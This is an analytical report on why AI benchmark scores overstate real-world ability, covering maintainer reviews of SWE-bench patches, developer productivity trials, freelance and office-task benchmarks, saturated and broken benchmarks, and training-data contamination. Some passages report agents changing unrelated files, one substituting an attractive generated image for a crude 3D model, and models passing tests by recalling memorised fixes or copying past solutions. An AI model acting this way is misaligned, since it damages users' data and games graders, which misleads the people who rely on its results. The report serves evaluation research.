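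OpenAI's internal figures show that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate doubled on tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. OpenAI's success rates are averages across tasks, so they don't show whether an agent that completed a task once would complete it again.

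## What happens when the same models are given real work

METR's time horizons and many agentic benchmarks are based mostly on tasks that a program can score. Several research groups have instead asked people who know the work whether they would accept the result, or have checked what else an agent changed while doing the task. Scores usually fall under these checks, sometimes by more than half.

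If every model loses the same number of points, their residuals don't change, but an employer who trusted a model's original score would still expect too much of it.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified runs automatic tests on code that an agent has repaired. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the proposed change, called a pull request or PR, and decides whether to merge it into the program. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the test results with maintainers' decisions.

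Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes, covering 95 of its 500 tasks. The changes came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automatic tests had passed 265 of the changes. The other 31 had failed and were included to check whether the tests reject good work. They did so on only one of 27 tasks. Nobody told the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change.

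The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged in the past, and they accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore measures the models against that rate:

adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with an acceptable change / 0.68

If the maintainers would merge a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. Adjusted merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

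That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is considerable with only 47 changes. The formula for the standard error of a proportion gives a plausible range of 55% to 81% for the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human work. At 55% the average difference would shrink to about 16 points, and at 81% it would grow to about 30. The tests passed too many changes in either case, but the size of the difference is less certain than the standard error suggests.

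It is also unclear whether the difference is growing. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but when the researchers included only the models that had led the benchmark at their release, the difference in growth was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor normally reads the comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest models tested date from the second half of 2025, so the study is better evidence about how to interpret a SWE-bench score than about what current models can do.

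### Developers with and without AI

The share of an agent's changes that a developer accepts doesn't show whether the agent saved time, partly because checking the changes takes time too. *METR measuring the impact of early 2025 AI* summarises a trial from early 2025 in which METR measured the time directly. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Nobody could have predicted this slowdown from SWE-bench Verified, where the best models of that period could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks on their own.

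METR (2026) reported on a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

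Both later intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks the true time saving was probably larger, because developers withheld the tasks where AI would help most from the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. Others declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged some.

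For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%, but if the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Measuring the time has also become harder, because developers now start an agent on one task and work on another while they wait. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

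An outside reanalysis supports the concern about withheld tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers apparently had some idea of where AI would help, so it would probably have saved more time on the tasks they withheld than on the ones they submitted.

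In October 2026, employees at Anthropic guessed in informal polls that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which was reviewing the company's internal data, treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It warned that even this might overstate the real improvement, because the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check.

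### Paid freelance projects

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) tests agents on 240 paid projects from 358 freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Half of the projects took the original freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Three reviewers compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

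When the benchmark appeared, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer rates of 6.3% (15 projects) for GPT-5.5, 8.3% (20) for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38) for Claude Fable 5. The margin of error on the highest figure is about 5 points either way, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be luck.

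Some of the rise comes from better conditions. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, while the newer models had $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The newer models also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. Nobody has published results for the old models under the new conditions, so it is unclear how much of the sixfold increase is due to the models themselves.

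Human review is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing it with an AI judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. The researchers adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate on four older systems matched the human rate of 3.3%. On two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share human reviewers accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human reviewers' share. Its ranking of the systems was still close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

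Such a judge could miss the flaw in one of GPT-5.5's projects. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer would have to inspect the 3D file to discover this, and current agents are weak at using 3D software.

The RLI results also show that time horizons are a limited predictor of performance outside software. Success rates did not fall as projects got longer in human time. The models failed to transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but took only minutes on some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A model with a horizon of several hours on METR's software tasks may therefore fail a short freelance job.

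In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the RLI and two similar benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a very high automation rate on the RLI would not show how well a model works with a client, because the RLI excludes projects that involve talking to one. In the office week, talking to the manager and the guests is a large part of the job.

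### Damage outside the requested result

An agent can produce exactly what the user asked for and still damage something else. If it pays the invoices correctly but overwrites last month's accounts, a grader that checks only the invoices gives it full marks.

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The benchmark has 1,600 everyday office tasks in seven languages, involving spreadsheets, documents, emails and calendars. Each task comes with about 20 irrelevant files, such as outdated versions of the document the agent needs. The pass rate is the share of tasks where the requested result is right. A stricter score, constrained task success, also requires every other file to be unchanged.

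| Model | Pass rate | Constrained task success | Difference (points) | Share of passes with a changed file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 49.2% | 10.1 | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 60.0% | 48.8% | 11.2 | 19% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 58.5% | 48.0% | 10.5 | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.9% | 24.1% | 16.8 | 41% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 21.5% | 10.8% | 10.7 | 50% |

Across all nine models, the difference was between 10.1 and 16.8 points. The last column divides this difference by the pass rate, which shows the risk more clearly. Gemini and EuroLLM lost almost the same number of points, but Gemini changed another file in about a sixth of the tasks it passed and EuroLLM in half. Stronger models did this in a smaller share of the tasks they passed, but still too often to work unsupervised on somebody's accounts.

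The stricter score may exaggerate the damage. It compares files byte by byte, so a harmless change counts as much as a deleted table. Each model also attempted each task only once, with a fixed set of commands and a limit of 30 steps. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were no longer the leading models when the benchmark appeared in September 2026, and the results don't show how often a model like GPT-6 Astra would make the same mistakes.

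The stricter score hardly changed the order of the models, except that GPT-5 and Gemini swapped first and second place. The RLI's AI judge also ranked systems well but got their absolute scores wrong, much as in the rebuilt ImageNet test.

### Full marks or partial credit

A score also depends on whether unfinished work earns credit. In the June 2026 paper on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra has a published score of 72.6% on the same benchmark, but that figure includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so comparing the two scores doesn't show how much better Astra is.

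Suppose every task has ten parts. An agent that gets eight parts right in every task scores 80% with partial credit and zero on full completion. Another agent finishes 80% of the tasks and gets nothing right on the rest, so it scores 80% either way. The two agents have the same partial-credit score, but the second is far more useful to an employer who wants finished work. The first may suit someone who is willing to finish the other two parts, if it is obvious which two those are.

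Scores can stay low even under a more lenient standard. In the merge study, METR also counted every test-passing change that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, but the models' scores were still only about half their scores on the automatic tests.

### Research that no program can mark

Open-ended research requires both long engineering work and judgement that is hard to automate. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported on agents that worked on unpublished AI research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

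Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and an original author may judge an agent more strictly than an ordinary reviewer would. The split between engineering and results is still informative. An agent gets constant feedback while writing code, because the code either runs or fails, but no similar signal shows whether an experiment answers the question or whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Lean provided the equivalent check for the Navier–Stokes result.

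### Evidence of broader progress

Agents have also completed large pieces of real work quickly. The programmer Jarred Sumner used them to port Bun, his tool for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days. A port moves an existing program to a different language or platform, so it normally has a clear standard of success, which is that the new version should do what the old one did. In that respect it is closer to a formal proof than to a week of office work. It is also only one success, and the person who knows the program best directed the work. Still, it shows that models can do well on more than small, artificial tasks.

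In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI improves suddenly at narrow sets of tasks (a "crashing wave"), which would make specialised scores misleading, or gradually at many tasks together (a "rising tide"). They collected over 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations and found mostly rising tides.

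This is the largest body of evidence against a wide gap between specialised and general ability, and it covers far more occupations than the benchmarks do. However, it includes only text-based tasks that a language model could address. Workers could judge the quality of a written answer, but not whether an agent would have changed the wrong file while producing it.

The RLI also supports the optimistic view. Its best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, while the leading models made great progress in mathematics. But the rise need not be the result of transfer from mathematics, and the RLI's test conditions had also improved.

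### Failures of the model and failures of the test

When an agent fails at realistic work, the model, the test or both may be at fault. Which it is depends on what information the agent had, what else it could have found and what the grader checked.

Many of the rejected changes in METR's merge study solved the problem but broke the project's conventions or were needlessly long. Automatic tests don't check for these faults, so a SWE-bench score overstates how much of the code a project could use. However, the study's set-up understated what the agents could do. An agent that received the maintainers' comments could probably have fixed many of the faults, and METR expects that better instructions would have prevented some of them. Unstated requirements are therefore largely a problem with the test, although a model that follows the style of the surrounding code without being told is a better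 agent. Of the five models, GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

Other rejected changes either failed to fix the fault or broke another part of the program, and the tests missed these mistakes. Correcting the tests would lower the score without making the agent any worse. Other flaws in SWE-bench's tests can cause correct solutions to fail, so the errors do not all favour the models.

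When an agent fails because it lacks context, it is harder to tell whether the model or the test is at fault. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 374 tasks built from questions that people had asked online. The best agent solved 35% and human participants solved 69%. The agents were 2025 products, so the scores are out of date, but the reasons for failure are still instructive. Some agents failed to find information on unfamiliar websites because they didn't know how the site worked. A new employee would have the same difficulty but could ask a colleague. The failure is partly due to the test if the agent has nobody to ask, but the model is at fault if the information is in a file it never opens. Human reviewers checked whether the files supplied with the WorldBench tasks contained enough information, so missing context is less likely to explain failures there.

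Some failures in LiveAgentBench had little to do with the model's ability. Li and colleagues counted a task as failed if the model's interface could not accept its attached file. With one harness, about 12% of tasks did not run properly because the software was unstable. A buyer of that product would run into the same faults, but these failures don't show how the model would do in a better harness.

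Side effects are primarily the model's failure, because a competent assistant leaves unrelated files alone without being told. A test that ignores them is also flawed, because it hides the damage. Similarly, the model substituted an invented picture of the bathroom that looked like the requested work, and an inattentive grader would have rewarded it.

Poor judgement of quality is the cause of failure most clearly due to the models. According to Scale AI, reviewers found amateurish work in 46% of the failed projects by the RLI's first agents and missing or unfinished parts in 36%; a project could have several faults. Many of these agents handed in work that a person would have recognised as unfinished. The Center for AI Safety found that newer agents still tend to be too optimistic about their own output, and that adding the critic improved the results. This improvement suggests that a model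 can sometimes see faults in its work that it overlooks while producing it.

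## How a benchmark stops telling models apart

On WorldBench, a stricter score lowered every model's result but hardly changed their order. When the best models have nearly the same score, their order becomes unreliable and the benchmark is useless for choosing between them. This saturation also weakens any estimate of the gap, because specialised scores can predict differences in agentic performance only if those scores still differ between models.

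### Three ways to lose a difference

The simplest cause is that the models pass nearly every task. If one model fails one task out of 100 and another fails three, their results differ on at most four tasks, and a second run could easily reverse their order. In OpenAI's table of results for GPT-6 Astra, for example, all five models listed scored either 97.5% or 98.5% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1.

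Errors in the tasks can create a false ceiling well below 100%. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have faulty graders that reject correct solutions. An ideal model would score about 90%, and anyone unaware of the errors would think a tenth of the tasks were still too hard for it. A score of 96% would be suspicious, because the model must have passed at least six of the ten faulty tasks. It may have guessed what the graders accept, seen the expected answers in training or exploited the graders. Faulty graders can also accept wrong solutions. If those ten graders accept anything, a model that solves half of the other 90 tasks scores 55%.

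Pass/fail grading can also hide a difference that the test has measured. If a test requires an agent to make a program at least 10% faster, an agent that makes it ten times faster gets the same mark as one that barely passes.

### A study of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the highest level the benchmark allows. It calls a benchmark stagnated if those scores are indistinguishable but still far from that level. Scores on a stagnated benchmark may separate again as models improve.

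To measure saturation, they compare the best score on a benchmark with the fifth-best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means that the differences between the top five models' scores are within the noise, and an index near 0 means that the scores are clearly different. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high. Of the 60 text-based benchmarks they examined, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

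The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. Some benchmarks have a few dozen tasks and others hundreds of thousands, so they used the square root of the number of tasks to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 86%. If the formula uses all 400 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 2.3 points and the index is 0.05. If it uses the square root, 20, the standard error is 10.3 points and the index is 0.86, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. When the researchers switched to the full number of tasks, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the order of the benchmarks was much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how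 many are highly saturated.

The index also doesn't test the second half of the definition. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models all scoring around 30% would get a high index even though most tasks remained unsolved.

Age and number of tasks were the properties most consistently associated with saturation. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% had a high index, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the strongest predictors when the researchers considered all the properties together. Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, partly because more tasks mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same scores. But a larger test really does detect smaller differences between models.

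Several supposed safeguards made no clear difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and those with varied tasks did no better than those built from templates. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Keeping the test data private didn't help, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

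Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as one example. Models now get nearly identical scores on its first version, as mentioned above.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. OpenAI had helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair tasks from an older one.

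The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so a solution that used any other name failed.
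- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One task came from a change that fixed three faults, but its description mentioned only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks. If each of them rejected every correct solution, an ideal model would score 418 out of 500, or about 84%. The best score, 80.9%, was already close to this, so most of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed. The 84% is only a rough limit, because some flawed tasks were very difficult but not impossible to pass, and the audit didn't cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved more reliably.

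Models could pass flawed tasks partly because they had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning identified the software version that had introduced it. For some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

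SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages and is meant to be harder and more realistic. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) moved its dashboard to the new benchmark because models were approaching the ceiling of the old one, according to its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, starting before OpenAI recommended the benchmark.

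In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and panels of five engineers judged 249 of them broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some tests were too strict, others were so limited that they accepted unfinished work, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading.

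A top score of 80.3% looks odd when about 30% of the tasks are broken. Overly generous tests explain part of it because they raise scores, but the agents found this to be the main fault in only 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. Another 23% to 25% of the benchmark was unfair to correct solutions. Even if the best model solved every other task, it must have passed at least 26 of these unfair tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. A model can sometimes pass an unfair task honestly by guessing an unstated requirement. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

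OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people use. But it had helped to build one of the benchmarks it criticised and had recommended the other. Independent researchers have also found that SWE-bench Verified accepts many faulty solutions.

### Better tests don't restore the ranking

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs from eight agent benchmarks and grouped the agents on each benchmark into tiers that it can't reliably separate. In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were spread over 19.2 points and formed three tiers. By September 2026, the top ten were within 3.6 points of one another and formed a single tier.

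Neighbours in that top ten differed by at most 1.4 points, but the benchmark can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more. The agents still had room to improve, because the ten together had solved 91% of the tasks, while none had solved much more than 80% alone. The solved tasks include at least 37 that OpenAI found to be flawed in its audit, so the 84% limit was not absolute.

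Dong and colleagues also used results from a stricter set of tests, which rejected 17.7% of the solutions that a typical agent had passed. Among the top 30 agents, this correction reduced the leading tier from 23 agents to five, so better tests helped identify the strongest group. Most of the other 18 remained tied with one another. The correction also reversed 8 of the 18 pairs of adjacent agents on the leaderboard that had different scores. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of adjacent agents was mostly noise.

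### Giving credit beyond a pass

Dong and colleagues found a clearer loss from pass/fail grading on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which contestants seek the best solution they can to a problem with no single right answer. The official contest scores separate the top ten models into three tiers. When the researchers counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten became one tier. Partial credit for runs below the median didn't separate them either, because nearly half of all runs beat the median and the lost differences were among those runs.

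Raising the pass mark seems an obvious solution, but it helps with one generation of models at the expense of another:

| Scoring rule | Tiers among the top ten, models released by the end of 2025 | Tiers among the top ten, later models | Earlier models with zero on every contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the level of the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the level of the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
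| Pass mark that best separates the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Graded score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

The graded score in the last row is Dong and colleagues' proposal:

score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

G is 1 if the work passes a basic validity check and 0 if it doesn't. J is the quantity the agent is meant to improve, J_base is a weak starting level, and J_ref is a strong human or expert result. Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and an expert made it four times faster. J_base is the original speed and J_ref is the expert's. An agent that doubles the speed scores log 2/log 4 = 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes the program 16 times faster scores 2. The maximum score is 3, which here means 64 times faster, and an agent that breaks the program scores 0.

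The logarithm makes each doubling of speed worth the same amount. The upper limit prevents one unusual task from deciding the whole result. On a benchmark of software speed, one expert had made a program only 0.1% faster. Without the limit, an agent that doubled that program's speed would score almost 700.

Giving extra credit for scores above the human level helps tell models apart only where many models have already reached that level. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, pass/fail grading separated the top ten into four tiers, while the graded score separated them into three. The ALE-Bench result is also limited, because Dong and colleagues had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 of the 95 later models and, with only 40 contests, are confident of two tiers rather than three.

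The graded score also requires a quantity to measure. Of the 89 tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, 18 compare a quantity with a threshold. Dong and colleagues found no such tests in samples from SWE-bench Verified, the computer-use benchmark OSWorld-Verified and τ²-Bench. In the office week, an agent either pays the right supplier or doesn't, and a person has to judge how well it planned the guests' visit.

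When a test measures a quantity, reporting only pass or fail can hide large differences between models. Dong and colleagues ran four models on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks and recorded the measurements that the tests normally discard. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail. On one task, all three passed on every run, but Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster and the other two made it 1.3 times faster. Each model had only three attempts per task, so the results are better evidence about individual tasks than about which model is better overall.

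Agents with the same pass rate can also differ greatly in cost. Six of the agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0 have published figures for how much text they processed in each run, and the highest was 7.3 times the lowest. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost separately, because a combined score would mostly rank models by price.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 of FrontierMath went from very low scores to saturation in 14 months. It consists of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians, each with a definite answer that a program can check. Epoch AI published two of the original 50 problems as examples and used the other 48 for scoring.

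*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model in July 2025, o4-mini, solved three of 48 problems, or 6.3%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a new record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro that October, a lead of one problem. GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38% by March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

Not all of these scores came from the same test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 the organisation raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, because models kept reaching it. In January 2026 it corrected two faulty problems and adjusted earlier scores. The grader for one of them had been rejecting correct answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

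In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected set of 12 June, for which Epoch AI fixed or removed 42% of the problems across all tiers. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, so 19 of the original 50 had been faulty. If none of those 19 could be solved as written, the highest possible score on the old set was about 62%.

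In October 2025, before the audit, Epoch AI found that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once across a large number of runs, and concluded that less than 70% were within reach of the models of the time. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach probably contained errors. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* cites Epoch AI's summary that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar.

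In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 problems left for scoring. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, or 36 problems. This ten-point lead could be luck. If Fable 5.1 also missed the one problem Astra missed, the models differed on four problems, all in Astra's favour. Two equally good models would produce a 4–0 split, in either direction, one time in eight. A better model could solve only one more problem than Astra, so Tier 4 can no longer measure how much better it is.

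### From fixed tests to open problems

In its May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI declared classic reasoning benchmarks dead. Its *AI in math* summarises the newsletter's advice that new benchmarks must give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading and human experts who do better than the models. Open problems give up the last. They also have no answers for a model to memorise and are hard enough that today's models have plenty of room to improve.

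Unsolved problems lack much of what makes a benchmark informative. They have no human success rate or working time to compare a model with. When a company chooses its own problems, as OpenAI did for the October manuscripts, others also have no fixed set of tasks on which to compare models.

A benchmark of open problems can also have a maximum possible score below 100%. Each problem in an earlier Epoch AI benchmark requires a concrete object, such as a graph with certain properties, that may not exist. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the benchmark's 50 problems have no solution of the required kind. FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids this by accepting either a proof or a disproof.

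It has the opposite weakness to Tier 4, since almost all the models' attempts fail, which can hide differences between models just as well as near-universal success. Astra had two successes out of 68 and the other four models had none, but two successes are too few to show that Astra is really ahead.

### What a saturated score still shows

A saturated score still provides a lower bound on ability. If the grading is sound and the model had not seen the answers, Astra's score of 40 out of 41 means it can solve the great majority of problems like those in Tier 4. The Wilson interval, which allows for the small number of problems, runs from about 87% to nearly 100%.

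The bound applies only to tasks of that kind. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. It scored 39% on a new version with vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. The new tasks may be harder, or exposure to the older vulnerabilities may have helped Astra on the original version.

Combining many benchmarks can restore some of the lost detail, as long as some of them are not saturated. In September 2026, Astra had a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, where Fable 5.1 led with 167.

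A saturated mathematics score could hide a gap between OpenAI's unreleased model and Astra. If the unreleased model solved all 41 problems in Tier 4, it would score 2.4 points higher than Astra, and a regression on that score would predict nearly the same agentic performance for both. If its agentic performance matched Astra's, the calculation would show almost no gap between the two models, even if the unreleased model were far better at mathematics.

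## How published scores come to overstate ability

A saturated benchmark score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, and even that bound can be too high. Developers can inflate a score, often without meaning to, through the data they train on, the results they choose to publish and the conditions they test under. A model can also raise its score by satisfying the grader without doing the task.

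### Contamination and how to detect it

Contamination can happen by accident. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, and companies train their models on public code, so the original fixes can easily end up in the training data.

One way to detect contamination is to ask a model for details that could come only from its training data. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach. GPT-5 was given the original fix, so another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed it. People then reviewed the strongest cases. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

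A success of this kind is strong evidence that the model has seen the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model may benefit from material it can't recite. The method also doesn't measure how many points the exposure added to the score. On SWE-bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete repair word for word. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro showed, however, that a benchmark with less contamination can still be unsound.

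The gap between a model's scores on old and new tasks, such as Astra's two results on ExploitBench, gives an estimate in points of how much the score on the old tasks overstates its ability. Some of the gap may exist because the new tasks are harder.

Developers can also train on material that resembles a test without containing its questions. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by the company LMArena, lets users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to votes by real users. Even so, the ArenaHard score clearly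 rose much more than general ability did.

OpenAI recommends protecting benchmark files with passwords and adding canary strings, unique markers that let developers find the files and remove them from training data. Canary strings work only if developers look for them. Unpublished tasks are safer, but testers who run them on a developer's servers are sending that developer the questions. Epoch AI mentions data security as a reason testers with private benchmarks might run open models elsewhere.

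### The best of several scores

Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score includes random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The noise averages out across the ten variants, but the variant with the highest score has probably been lucky. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent between variants, the expected error is

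expected excess = e × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and e is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. For ten draws e is about 1.54, so the published score should be about 3.1 points too high. With two variants the excess is 1.1 points, with 27 it is 4.0 and with 50 it is 4.5, so the first few variants account for most of it.

On a leaderboard as crowded as SWE-bench Verified's, three points can move an agent most of the way up the top ten.

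If the variants differ in true ability, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true abilities also have a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest scorer of ten should then score about 4.4 points above the average, with half of that lead due to ability and half to luck. On average, retesting the winner on fresh tasks removes the half due to luck.

A published score also overstates ability when a developer picks the best of several prompts, harnesses or repeated runs. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many the developer tried.

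### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had labelled this version "experimental", but many users assumed it was the released model. The released model gave shorter, plainer answers. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below rivals that were months old, according to Neowin. A Meta executive denied accusations that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores.

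Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the platform in March 2025, shortly before the release. Developers could see the private results and choose which model to make public. To measure the advantage of testing several entries, the researchers entered two identical copies of their own small model. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

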